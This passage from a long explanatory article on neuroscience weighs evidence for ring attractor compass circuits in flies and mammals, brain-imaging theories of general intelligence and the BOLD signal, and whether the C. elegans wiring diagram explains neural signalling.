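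Skaggs and colleagues produced this effect with two extra sets of cells, which they called rotation cells. A right-hand rotation cell fires only when the head direction cell at its own place on the ring is active and the inner ear signals a right turn. It then excites the head direction cells to its right. Landmarks correct the errors that build up. Their connections to the head direction cells strengthen by a version of Hebb's rule, so a landmark gains control over those cells only if its bearing stays steady. This fits earlier experiments, in which a white card on the wall had less influence on head direction cells in rats that experimenters had disoriented before each training session.

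### Why a few electrodes could not decide

Head direction cells could instead have no connections with one another and receive the animal's direction from another part of the brain, which computes it from the senses. A cell that prefers direction θᵢ would then fire at a rate f(ψ − θᵢ), where ψ is the computed direction. The ring theory gives the same firing rate and differs only in that the cells themselves maintain ψ.

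The evidence from pairs of cells available to Skaggs and colleagues therefore fits both accounts. Whenever physiologists recorded two head direction cells together, anything that shifted one cell's preferred direction shifted the other's by the same amount. In one session, an electrode picked up stray spikes from a neighbouring cell, and both cells' preferred directions drifted together from west to south-southwest. But two unconnected cells would also shift together if they received the same faulty estimate.

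Part of the problem was that researchers recorded too few cells. With tuning 90 degrees wide, two cells cover at most half of the circle, so researchers would miss a second bump in the other half. Using larger recordings, Adrien Peyrache, György Buzsáki and colleagues reported in 2015 that groups of head direction cells in mice keep their relationships during sleep, with a single bump that wanders even though the head is still. The senses can hardly be driving that bump. It could still originate in another circuit, with the recorded cells only reflecting that circuit's activity. The Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) reported that nobody had definitive evidence of where a ring attractor might be in the rat brain.

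Experiments that could separate the two accounts need either the whole population in view or control over chosen cells.

| Test | If the cells hold the bump themselves | If inputs impose the bump |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all information about direction | One bump remains and slowly drifts | The bump fades |
| Activate cells at a second place on the ring | The stronger bump suppresses the other | Both bumps can exist at once |
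| Stop activating those cells | The new bump stays where it is | Activity returns to the old direction |
| Trace the connections | Excitation between neighbours, wider inhibition, and turning cells that connect one step round | No particular pattern |

### Reading and overwriting the fly's compass

The ellipsoid body is a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the fruit fly's brain. About 50 neurons, called E-PG or *compass* neurons, each send dendrites into one wedge of it, so a microscope can image the entire population at once.

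Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, held a fly's head still while it walked on a ball floating on air. The ball's rotation controlled a scene that turned around the fly on a curved screen. Calcium imaging of a ring of 16 wedges showed a single bump of activity, about 82 degrees wide on average, that moved around the ring as the fly turned relative to a bright stripe. A scene with many features still produced one bump of nearly the same width, whereas a map of the visual scene would have shown a wider and more complicated pattern.

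In complete darkness, the bump kept following the fly's turns, but its error grew. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes stayed in place for more than 30 seconds. The calcium sensor's glow fades in about 0.4 seconds, so Seelig and Jayaraman could rule out afterglow as the explanation. Occasionally the bump became too faint to see while the fly stood still, then reappeared in the expected wedges when the fly moved again.

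*Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) lists five properties of ring attractors in these recordings, including persistence and a preference for one of two competing landmarks. The recordings alone did not establish the mechanism, because each neuron might have kept itself active without input from the others, and Seelig and Jayaraman did not know how the neurons influenced one another.

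Two years later Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, created artificial bumps. They gave the compass neurons a light-sensitive protein as well as the calcium sensor, and aimed a laser at one of eight places on the ring for about a second while the fly flew on a tether. As activity grew at the chosen place, the fly's existing bump shrank and vanished. After they turned the laser off, the artificial bump settled at a normal height, then stayed in place for several seconds or slowly drifted away. The same laser had no such effect in flies without the light-sensitive protein.

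The artificial bump might only have blocked the sensory input to the rest of the ring, so Kim and colleagues stimulated two places at once, holding the laser power fixed at one and increasing it at the other. Once the increasing power passed some threshold, activity at the second place always suppressed activity at the first, even though the laser was still driving the first. The theory predicts this if the neurons inhibit one another.

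In the fly, the bump usually drifted to neighbouring wedges, which also ruled out a simpler circuit in which every neuron inhibits all the others equally. Such a winner-take-all circuit would also hold one bump, but noise would make the bump jump to random places.

These results are strong evidence that the compass neurons help to maintain the fly's sense of direction. If they only copied a bump held elsewhere, the artificial bump should have disappeared when the light went off. It is less clear from this experiment how the fly uses its sense of direction. Flies that were steering by a stripe turned more when the laser moved their bump, but their turns varied more when the bump had moved further.

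### Tracing the ring

Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017) found the rotation cells in the fly as well, as they report in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*. The activity of these neurons reflects both the fly's direction and its turning. One set responds to clockwise turns, and its mirror image responds to anticlockwise turns. Their connections to the compass neurons are offset around the ring, so they move the bump as the fly turns.

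Modellers had mostly inferred connections in this region by checking whether two cell types overlapped in light microscope images. Overlap is poor evidence of a synapse, the same problem Golgi and Ramón y Cajal had faced. Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018), in *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, tested 70 pairs of cell types directly by activating one type with light and watching for a response in the other. In 2020 Daniel Turner-Evans, Vivek Jayaraman and colleagues traced the compass circuit with electron microscopy. They found the loops of excitation, the wider inhibition and the turning pathway that the theory required, along with connections between the branches of cells that nobody had predicted.

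*A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues, 2021) extended this to every neuron in the central complex, the larger region containing the ellipsoid body. A complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* did not explain the worm's behaviour in the same way, but anatomists studying the fly had a specific circuit to look for and recordings of the circuit's activity.

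### What the theory had wrong or left open

The theory did not specify the exact shape of the connections, and the cosine version fits the fly data poorly. It predicts that forcing a bump to jump halfway round the ring takes a stronger push than forcing it a quarter of the way. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in the laser power needed, and the push was weaker than the cosine model requires. A model with narrow excitation between neighbours and uniform inhibition fitted better. Kim and colleagues add that the cosine model could also match how often the bump jumped when they moved a stripe, under other assumptions about how much the visual input varies.

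Skaggs and colleagues also assumed that landmarks excite the matching head direction cells. In 2019 two groups working on flies found that visual neurons instead inhibit the compass neurons, and that experience adjusts this inhibition. These findings still fit the idea that an animal learns which landmarks to steer by.

The small size of the fly's network was also puzzling, because theorists had assumed that a smooth compass needs very many neurons. The cosine model shows why. With only eight neurons, the bump always settles on one of them when J₁ is 4.5 and midway between two when J₁ is 3.5, so in either case the network can store only eight directions. When J₁ is exactly 4, neither position is favored and the bump can rest anywhere. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (Noorman et al., 2024) showed mathematically that very small networks can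 hold a continuous value if their connection strengths are finely tuned, though this makes them more sensitive to noise. Researchers don't yet know how a fly's brain reaches and maintains this tuning.

Even with a correct diagram of the ring, researchers can infer little about how well it performs. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* (2020) compares simplified circuits from flies and locusts. Both are rings, but small differences in where dendrites spread change how well each circuit follows fast turns and holds a steady direction.

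### Head direction cells in mammals since then

Nobody has yet repeated the full set of fly experiments in a mammal. Noorman and colleagues noted in 2024 that the connections among mammalian head direction cells could not yet be measured. Recordings of many cells at once have also complicated the simple ring model. In *Population dynamics of head-direction neurons during drift and reorientation*, Ajabi, Keinath and colleagues (2023) imaged these cells in mice while rotating a landmark. The activity varied in overall strength as well as in position on the ring, and its strength predicted how quickly the internal compass realigned.

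More recent analyses can appear to confirm the theory without testing it. *Modeling Neural Activity with Conditionally Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports a ring attractor in recordings from the mouse thalamus, but the fitting procedure receives the animal's true head direction as an input, so the ring could come from the cells' tuning alone. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (July 2026) builds a directional ring attractor into its model of the rodent brain. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* (April 2026), a review, concludes more cautiously that the behaviour of the bump when cues conflict may reflect an attractor.

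The tools for tracing the circuit are still slow. *Protocol for identifying head direction cells in mice* (2026) describes how to record from a single cell in an awake mouse, fill it with dye and find it later under a microscope. This links one cell's activity to its shape and type, but testing the ring theory requires knowing the connections among many cells.

### The torus in grid cells

The best-known relative of the ring theory concerns an animal's position rather than its direction. Each *grid cell* in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular hexagonal pattern. Theorists proposed that a sheet of connected neurons holds a bump of activity that moves in two dimensions as the animal walks. Because the pattern repeats, moving by one full repeat along either of two directions brings the activity back to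 where it started. A surface that closes on itself in two directions is a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut.

Detecting a torus requires recording many cells at once. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) used dense silicon probes to record hundreds of grid cells in rats. Their analysis treats the activity at each moment as a point in a space with one axis per cell. It then grows a ball around each point and looks for holes that persist as the balls merge. Points on a ring leave one loop, while points on a torus leave two loops and an enclosed cavity. The grid cell activity showed the torus pattern, and each cell kept its place on the torus in different surroundings and during sleep.

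The torus in waking rats is weaker evidence than it looks, because cells with regular hexagonal firing patterns tend to produce one whatever drives them. The sleep recordings are stronger evidence, because a sleeping rat is not moving through a room. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports a torus in head-fixed mice running on a wheel, even though they could only run forwards or backwards.

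Later work has questioned whether the torus reveals how the circuit is wired. Judging such a method requires a *baseline*, the result it gives when the structure it is meant to find is absent. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (2025), di Sarra, Jha and Roudi simulated grid cells that had no connections with one another. When they added the rhythmic fluctuations that real grid cells show, the torus appeared much as it does in recordings. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* (2024) describes connected cells whose wiring forms a one-dimensional attractor, and their activity also lay on a torus. Different wiring can therefore produce a torus, so finding one doesn't identify the wiring behind it.

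An experiment like Kim and colleagues' would be more informative. Researchers would push the activity to a chosen point on the torus, stop stimulating, and see whether it stayed there. In the fly, a laser can move the activity this way because neurons with similar preferred directions lie side by side. Grid cells with different firing positions are largely mixed together, so researchers would have to identify each cell from its activity, then stimulate the right ones individually.

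## What general intelligence is in the brain: evidence from scanners

The ring theory described about 50 neurons, and experimenters could watch them all at once and shift their activity with a laser. Theories of general intelligence deal with whole human brains, and they start from a pattern in test scores. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. For more than a century, psychologists have accepted this pattern but disagreed about its cause. Since the 1980s, some have looked for the cause with scanners, which mostly track blood and sugar rather than neurons firing.

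### The general factor and its rivals

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks with their performance on simple tests of the senses. In one small group of boys, marks in classics correlated at 0.83 with marks in French and at 0.66 with the ability to tell musical notes apart. Every correlation in the group was positive. Spearman proposed that each score depends on a *general factor*, or *g*, that contributes to every test, and on a specific ability that matters for only one. In *The Abilities of Man* (1927) he guessed that g is a mental energy that powers many separate mental engines. He could not measure this energy, so g remained a quantity calculated from test scores.

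Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that scores on mental tests can correlate positively without a general factor. He used dice to make up scores in which each artificial test drew on a random selection of independent elements. Any two selections overlapped, so the scores correlated much as Spearman's did. Thomson thought that real tests sample the mind's many small processes in the same way. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, *mutualism*, in which abilities start out independent and help one another grow. For instance, a child with a good memory learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes new facts easier to remember.

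Test scores alone can't decide between these explanations. Take ten tests in which every pair has a correlation of 0.36, which is a plausible figure. In Spearman's account, each score could be

score = 0.6 g + 0.8 s

where g and the specific ability s are independent and each has a variance of one. Two tests share only g, so their correlation is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

In Thomson's account, each test adds up a random sample of many independent processes. If each of ten tests samples 3,600 of 10,000 processes, any two tests will share about 1,296, which gives a correlation of 1,296/3,600 = 0.36. Most likely, no process takes part in all ten tests.

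In the mutualist account, each ability has its own independent limit K, and growth stops when

x = K + m × (sum of the other nine abilities)

where x is the ability's final level and m is the strength of the help. If b = m/(1 − 9m) and c = 2b + 10b², the correlation between any two abilities is c/(1 + c). An m of 0.065 again gives 0.36.

If the underlying quantities follow bell curves, the three models also produce the same overall distribution of scores, apart from small chance differences in how Thomson's selections overlap, so testing even a million people wouldn't show which model is right. A statistician would extract the same general factor from all three sets of scores, but only Spearman's model contains a single thing for a scanner to find. Real correlations are unequal, but all three models can also fit unequal correlations if the weights, selections or couplings differ between tests.

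Following the same people over time is more informative. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported on 785 people aged 14 to 25, each tested twice. Those who started with a better vocabulary gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. Mutualism predicts this, though a good school might also produce it.

### No benchmark outside the tests

Intelligence testing lacks ground truth, in the sense used for the neuron dispute. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, traces the problem to the first intelligence scale, which Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised in 1905 to help Paris schools identify children who needed special classes. Binet had no theory of which questions measured intelligence, so he wanted the scores to agree with outside judgments such as teachers' assessments. Akbay describes what followed as a closed circuit, in which psychologists adjusted definitions, tests and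 explanations of intelligence to fit one another.

Physicists once had a similar problem with temperature. Their earliest instruments responded to pressure as well as heat, and physicists had no true temperature to check the readings against. They solved the problem gradually, using each better instrument to improve the theory of heat and the improved theory to design a better instrument. Akbay finds no such back-and-forth between theory and instruments in intelligence testing, whose most popular scales have kept almost the same content and format for a century.

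Some evidence lies outside the circuit. In 2001 Lawrence Whalley and Ian Deary reported that Aberdeen children who had scored higher on a test in 1932, at age 11, were more likely to be alive at 76. Nobody had chosen the questions to predict survival. The scores evidently measure something that matters outside school, but we can't tell from survival what that is, since a healthier childhood could both raise scores and lengthen life. Akbay thinks brain-based theories could break the circuit, to the extent that they add observations that don't come from testing.

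### Efficient brains and a reasoning network

The first influential scanner result went against Spearman's guess about energy. In 1988 Richard Haier and colleagues injected a radioactive form of glucose, the brain's main fuel, into the blood of eight men, who then worked on Raven's matrices, a test in which the solver picks the missing piece of an abstract pattern. Using *positron emission tomography* (PET), which detects radioactive tracers like this one, they found that the men with higher scores had used less glucose. Haier's group concluded that intelligent brains are efficient, and in 1992 they found that glucose use also fell as people practised the video game Tetris.

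With eight people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could detect only a very large effect. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who find the puzzles easy may use less energy simply by not needing to try as hard. In 1995 Gerald Larson, Haier and colleagues adjusted the difficulty of a memory task to each person's ability, and the more able group used more glucose on the harder version. Later reviewers found mixed evidence that more able people's brains are more efficient, with stronger support from easy and moderately difficult tasks.

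Rex Jung and Haier proposed a different kind of theory in 2007, after reviewing 37 imaging studies. In their *parieto-frontal integration theory*, areas towards the back of the brain process what a person sees and hears. The parietal lobes, at the upper rear, work out the abstract structure of this information, and the frontal lobes try out possible answers. The anterior cingulate, on the inner surface of the brain, then helps select one response and suppress the others. In this theory, people differ in intelligence partly because this network, including the long fibres that connect its parts, works better in some brains than others.

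This theory is closer to a mechanism than "efficiency" is, because it names brain areas and assigns each a function. But the evidence for it was mostly that these areas appeared repeatedly across studies, and few of them appeared in even half of the studies that used the same kind of scan. The theory is also compatible with every explanation of g. The network might supply a general resource, contain the processes that most tests happen to sample, or be where abilities strengthen one another.

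### How many people a study needs

Most early studies of intelligence and the brain involved a few dozen people at most. To see how much that matters, suppose the true correlation between some brain measure and intelligence is 0.10. Statisticians convert a correlation r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

because z has a simple standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of people. With n = 25 the error is 0.21, and 95 per cent of studies would report a correlation somewhere between −0.31 and 0.48. With n = 2,000 the error is 0.022 and the range shrinks to between 0.06 and 0.14.

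Significant correlations from small studies also tend to be too large. With 25 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant, so if the true correlation is 0.10, any significant result will overstate its size at least fourfold. Only about 7 or 8 studies in 100 would get a significant result, and roughly one in ten of those would get the direction wrong. If journals mostly publish significant results, their readers will see large effects that don't agree with one another.

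In 2022 Scott Marek, Nico Dosenbach and colleagues used data from about 50,000 people in three large scanning projects to correlate measures of brain structure and function with cognitive ability and mental health. The typical correlation was about 0.01 in size, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. The median imaging study had about 25 participants, and Marek's team concluded that studies of this kind need thousands to produce reliable results.

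Marek's result applies to differences between people. An experimenter who asks which areas respond when people start to calculate can compare scans of the same person, and 25 participants may be plenty. Jung and Haier's theory draws on both kinds of evidence, so Marek's result weakens the claim that this network explains why some people score higher. It does less to weaken the claim that people use the network to reason.

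Other researchers objected that Marek's group had concentrated on single brain measures. In 2023 Tamas Spisak, Ulrike Bingel and Tor Wager showed that models combining many measures could replicate with a few hundred people, and sometimes fewer, provided that researchers tested each model on people it had not been fitted to. Marek's group answered that larger samples still produce models that predict better. Others recommended collecting more data from each person, because a noisy brain measure hides part of any real correlation:

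observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scan × reliability of test)

Reliability here runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1. If the true correlation is 0.30 and the test's reliability is 0.9, the observed correlation will average 0.18 with a scan reliability of 0.4 and about 0.25 with a scan reliability of 0.8.

Leon Ooi, Thomas Yeo and colleagues worked out the trade-off between scanning more people and scanning each person for longer in *Nature* in 2025. For scans of up to about 20 minutes, doubling the scan time improved predictions about as much as doubling the number of people. Beyond that, adding people helped more. But each new participant brings costs such as recruitment. Once the team included these, scans of about 30 minutes were the best value on average, 22 per cent cheaper than 10-minute scans for the same accuracy. Longer scans reduce the need for enormous samples,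 but 25 people are still too few to study differences in intelligence.

### Blood oxygen as a proxy

Larger samples and longer scans reduce random error, but the scanner may still be measuring the wrong thing. Most newer studies of intelligence use fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen. When neurons become more active, they use more oxygen, and nearby vessels usually deliver more than enough extra blood to replace it. Haemoglobin without oxygen weakens the scanner's signal, so the surplus of oxygen-rich blood strengthens it. Researchers call this the *BOLD* (blood-oxygen-level-dependent) signal.

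A standard formula, the Davis model, shows how the proxy can fail. With typical values from recent studies, it is

change in signal = M × (1 − m^1.3 / f^1.07)

where m is oxygen use and f is blood flow, each divided by its baseline value, and M is the largest possible rise, here 5.5 per cent. Suppose oxygen use goes up by 3.1 per cent. If blood flow goes up by 6.5 per cent, the signal rises by 0.15 per cent. If flow goes up by only 1 per cent, the signal *falls* by 0.16 per cent, although the tissue is using exactly as much extra oxygen as before.

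Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured how often the BOLD signal and oxygen use change in opposite directions. They scanned 40 healthy adults who completed number series such as 33, 38, 48, ? (the answer is 63) or did an easy control task with letters. They estimated oxygen use in each condition by multiplying blood flow by the share of oxygen that the tissue extracts and by the oxygen content of arterial blood.

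Where the BOLD signal rose, the averages fitted the usual interpretation. The signal went up by an average of 0.37 per cent, blood flow by 6.5 per cent and oxygen use by 3.1 per cent. Where the signal fell, average blood flow and oxygen use hardly changed. But individual *voxels*, the small blocks that make up the image, often differed from the averages. In this comparison, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction to the signal in 31 per cent of voxels with a significant rise in signal and 66 per cent of those with a significant fall. Across tasks, this happened in about 40 per cent of voxels with a significant change in signal.

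A fault in particular voxels seems unlikely to explain all of this. Thirty of the participants also recalled events from their own lives, a task that activates the *default mode network*, a set of regions usually more active at rest than during demanding tasks. In many of the same voxels, the signal rose by about 0.3 per cent during remembering and fell by about 0.3 per cent during calculation. Estimated oxygen use rose during both tasks, by 3.5 per cent for remembering and 1.7 per cent for calculation.

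These estimates of oxygen use also come from a model. Epp and colleagues inferred the extracted share of oxygen from the tissue's magnetic properties and blood volume instead of using PET with radioactive oxygen, the best direct method. Errors in several scans can therefore affect the final estimate. The team measured blood volume during the calculation task in only ten participants and used those results to estimate the change in the other thirty.

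*Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* (Goltermann, Huth and Büchel, 2026) argues that noise explains most of the apparent reversals. Suppose oxygen use truly rises by 1 per cent in every voxel, but estimates vary between people with a standard deviation of 25 per cent. The average of 40 people then has a standard error of about 4 per cent and will be below zero in 40 per cent of voxels, even though none has reversed. An earlier simulation by Huth, with effect sizes from the original experiment and moderate noise, also produced about 40 per cent.

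Goltermann and colleagues then reanalysed data from 38 of the 40 participants and found that the change in oxygen use did not differ reliably from zero in 77.2 per cent of voxels. The table compares the two analyses of the calculation task, as percentages of voxels with a significant BOLD change.

| Analysis | BOLD signal | Oxygen use in the same direction | Oxygen use in the opposite direction | No reliable change |
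|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epp and colleagues | Rises | 69 | 31 | Not separated |
| Epp and colleagues | Falls | 34 | 66 | Not separated |
| Goltermann and colleagues | Rises | 26.0 | 0.4 | 73.6 |
| Goltermann and colleagues | Falls | 1.7 | 14.6 | 83.7 |

The reply removes most of the support for the claim that oxygen use often falls where the signal rises. The usual interpretation of a falling signal is still in doubt, because oxygen use increased in about nine in ten of the voxels where the signal fell and oxygen use changed reliably.

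The large "no reliable change" column is also ambiguous. A reviewer of *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* points out that those voxels could have had either no metabolic change or a change hidden by noise. Another reviewer asks whether the reanalysis made the column larger by calculating oxygen use differently from Epp and colleagues, who had chosen their method partly to limit noise.

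Measuring glucose use provides a check that doesn't depend on the same oxygen model. Blazey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Task-evoked deactivations*, scanned 22 adults aged 65 to 78 with PET and fMRI together. On separate days the participants rested, pressed a button when they saw a moving pattern, or completed words from their first three letters. Glucose use generally rose where the BOLD signal rose. It did not fall where the signal fell, and often increased there, most clearly in the posterior cingulate, part of the default mode network, during the word task.

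During the word task, estimated glucose use was higher than at rest in all 248 regions, but the increase was statistically clear in only 45. When Blazey and colleagues divided each region's uptake by the average for the whole brain, uptake appeared to fall in some regions, only because it had risen less there than elsewhere. The same choice of baseline affects any claim that more intelligent people's brains use less energy, because "less" could mean less glucose overall or a smaller share of the total. The team could not exclude decreases of up to 5 per cent in some regions, and glucose use is not identical to oxygen use, so their results support Epp's on falling signals but do not confirm the exact figures.

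Other work has found closer agreement between the BOLD signal and metabolism. Hahn, Reed and colleagues (2023), in *High-temporal resolution functional PET/MRI reveals coupling between human metabolic and hemodynamic brain*, infused the tracer continuously to image glucose use every three seconds. In 35 volunteers doing a memory task, both signals rose in frontal and parietal regions and in the motor cortex. Hahn and colleagues compared the timing of the two signals only in regions where both had already risen, so their result provides little evidence about regions where the signals might disagree. In the default mode network, they too found falling BOLD signals alongside varied patterns of glucose use.

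Metabolism is only a proxy for what neurons do. The Transmitter describes research on mice in which blood flow reflected the activity of neurons involved in arousal as well as the overall firing rate. Someone who is more alert during a test might therefore produce a different signal even if their reasoning is no different.

This weakens the efficiency theory more than the parieto-frontal theory, which relies largely on rising signals and on brain structure. In 2013 Ulrike Basten and colleagues scanned 52 people during a memory task and compared the signals with scores on Raven's matrices. In regions where the signal rose with difficulty, higher scorers had larger rises, which counts against efficiency. Higher scorers also had smaller falls in regions where the signal fell, and Basten's team took this as evidence for efficiency because they treated a fall as a sign of mental effort. But researchers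 don't yet know how a fall relates to the energy neurons use.

Comparing people is also difficult because M in the Davis model depends partly on how much oxygen a person's tissue extracts at baseline. Epp and colleagues estimated M at 11.2 ± 1 per cent on average. For the same changes in blood flow and oxygen use, a person with an M of 12.2 per cent will have a signal about a fifth larger than a person with an M of 10.2 per cent. A researcher could easily mistake this for a difference in brain activity.

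### Predicting g and explaining it

Brain scans can predict g to a modest degree. In 2018 Julien Dubois, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues used about an hour of resting scans from each of 884 young adults to measure how activity in different regions rose and fell together. Their model's predictions for people left out of its training data correlated at 0.46 with g, accounting for about a fifth of the variation. In a 2015 analysis of many earlier studies, brain volume correlated at 0.24 with IQ, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation.

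A model can predict cognitive scores from brain activity by picking up things that merely accompany high scores. In 2022 Abigail Greene, Todd Constable and colleagues found that such models kept failing for the same people. These people's scores tended to differ from what their social background and other characteristics would suggest. The models had apparently learned a profile of the typical high scorer as well as something about thinking.

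Even a scanner that predicted test scores as well as possible would not show whether a general factor exists. In the ten-test example, an error-free measurement of Spearman's g would have a correlation of 0.92 with the total score. If Thomson was right and there is no general factor, a scanner that added up how well each of the 10,000 small processes was working would produce the same correlation. A better scan or a larger sample would only make the estimate of that correlation more precise.

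Researchers would learn more by changing one part of the system and observing which abilities change. If g is a single resource, reducing it by one standard deviation should lower all ten scores at once, by 0.6 standard deviations each. In the mutualist example, damage that lowers one ability's own limit by 10 points eventually lowers that ability by about 11 points and each of the others by about 1.5, and the smaller losses take time to appear. In Thomson's model, a small enough injury would affect only the tests that use the processes it removed.

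Strokes and other injuries are the nearest thing to such an experiment in people. In 2010 Jan Gläscher, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues mapped brain damage in 241 patients and found that low g was associated with damage to particular frontal and parietal areas, mostly on the left, and to the fibres between them. This is better evidence for Jung and Haier's network than any correlation with a scan, because the injury presumably came before the low scores. But these injuries are far too large to separate the explanations of g, just as Lashley's lesions were too large to distinguish total mass from scattered specialised cells. Scores on many tests will fall together whether the injury has weakened one general resource or destroyed thousands of small processes that the tests share.

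## Whether a wiring diagram explains behaviour: the worm C. elegans

Strokes and lesions destroy too many connections at once to show what any one of them does. One remedy is to map every connection first, producing what neuroscientists call a *connectome*. Many have hoped that knowing where each neuron gets its input and sends its output would let them work out how the nervous system produces behaviour. This partly worked for the fly's compass circuit, where researchers had the ring theory to guide them. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a harder test, because biologists have had a nearly complete map of its connections since 1986 but no comparable theory of the whole system.

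### Mapping 302 neurons by hand

The biologist Sydney Brenner chose to study the worm in 1965. It is about a millimetre long, and the hermaphrodite, the usual sex, has only 302 neurons, which are nearly the same from one animal to the next. Brenner thought that with so few cells, electron microscopy of successive slices could reveal the complete circuitry. According to *Introduction to C. elegans*, this was achieved about twenty years later.

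*The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986) describes how the team mapped the worm's wiring. They cut worms into slices about 50 nanometres thick and photographed them. On the prints, they labelled each nerve fibre in pen and repeated the label from slice to slice until the fibre reached a cell body. They did most of this by hand, on about 8,000 prints. They then listed the synapses along every fibre. Because a synapse joins two fibres, it should appear in two lists, so the team rechecked any that appeared in only one. A fibre that seemed to belong to two cell bodies, or to none, also indicated a mistake, usually that someone had put its label on a neighbouring fibre in a later slice.

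The finished map had about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 contacts between neurons and muscles, and 600 electrical synapses. The team combined slices from several worms to make it, and one stretch of the body came from a male because they had no hermaphrodite slices of that part. They checked the most tangled region against another animal and found few significant differences. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) reports that a major gap remained among the neurons of the ventral cord, the main nerve along the worm's underside.

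The micrographs leave the strength of each synapse uncertain and often don't show whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. White and colleagues named other omissions, including *neuropeptides*, short chains of amino acids that some neurons release. These can drift to cells that receive no synapse from the releasing neuron. The map also doesn't record each cell's current state, which affects how the cell responds to an input.

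These omissions matter even in the smallest circuit. Take a neuron that excites itself through ten synapses, each of strength s. Its activity x follows

τ dx/dt = −x + 10 s x + I

where I is the input from outside and τ sets how fast the neuron responds. If s is 0.08, activity settles at 5I and fades when the input stops. If s is 0.11, the feedback outweighs the natural decay, and activity grows until something else limits it. Both neurons would look the same under the microscope.

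### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Experimenters had to excite single neurons and record the others to see where signals go. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, bred worms whose neurons all contained a light-sensitive protein, a calcium sensor and coloured markers that identify each cell. They held a worm still, aimed a laser at one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and recorded the activity of the other neurons in the head. Thirty seconds later they stimulated another neuron.

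The head has 188 neurons, which makes 188 × 187 = 35,156 possible pairs of sender and receiver. The team measured 23,433 of these pairs, about two thirds, using 113 worms. In 1,310 of the measured pairs, about 6 per cent, the receiver responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Many of the others passed neither this test nor a separate one for the absence of a response, so the remaining 94 per cent cannot all be classed as silent.

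The wiring diagram was right on average, in that pairs of neurons with a direct synapse were more likely to respond than pairs linked only through other cells. But a large fraction of the directly connected pairs counted as having no functional connection, and some pairs without a direct synapse responded strongly.

A signal can also take an indirect route, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network for a fairer comparison. They took the strength of each connection from its synapse count and its sign from gene expression. Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to have larger measured ones. Across all pairs, though, the score for agreement was below zero. That score is

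R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, even after the team scaled its predictions to fit as well as possible. Measurement noise alone can't explain this, because it pulls a correct model's score towards 0 but not, on average, below it.

Wrong connection strengths and signs were an obvious possible cause of the mismatch. For example, the neuron AFD has the chemistry to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but excites it because it also releases a peptide. When Randi and colleagues fitted all the strengths and signs to their measurements, without adding any connections, agreement improved but was still poor.

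Next the team tested worms with a mutation in *unc-31*, a gene needed to release peptides and some other chemicals outside synapses. The wiring predicted responses better in these mutants than in ordinary worms, though again not well. The clearest example is the neuron RID, which has few outgoing connections, all of them weak. Stimulating it excited three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would stay quiet, and the mutation weakened or abolished those responses. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only by signals outside synapses.

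If such signals explained the whole mismatch, the mutants should have matched the wiring diagram, but they did not. Some of the remaining mismatch probably comes from the simulation, which relies on assumptions about how quickly cells respond and how their inputs combine. Some may come from the worms, which were immobilised during the recordings and belong to a strain that crawls at no more than a fifth of normal speed even when free. Responses between the same pair of neurons could also appear on one trial and not on the next, or even change from excitation to inhibition, presumably because the state of the network had changed.

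Randi and colleagues also tried to predict which neurons' activity rises and falls together in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, the simulation did somewhat better, and the atlas did best. Part of the atlas's lead came from the researchers choosing to drive the six neurons that gave the closest match. Modellers have since begun to check their models against the atlas, as *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) does for a simulated circuit that controls forward and backward crawling.

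### A second network without wires

In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) mapped where peptide signals could go. They drew a link from one neuron to another if the first switches on the gene for a peptide, the second switches on the gene for a matching receptor, and their fibres run in the same bundle. The matches came from laboratory tests of more than 55,000 peptide-receptor combinations.

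Even under this rule, 34 per cent of all possible pairs of neurons have a peptide link, while 2.5 per cent are linked by synapses. If peptides can travel anywhere within the same region of the body, the peptide figure rises to 44 per cent. One pair of neuron types could communicate through 18 different combinations of peptide and receptor. The CAN neurons, which have no chemical synapses, have peptide links with much of the nervous system.

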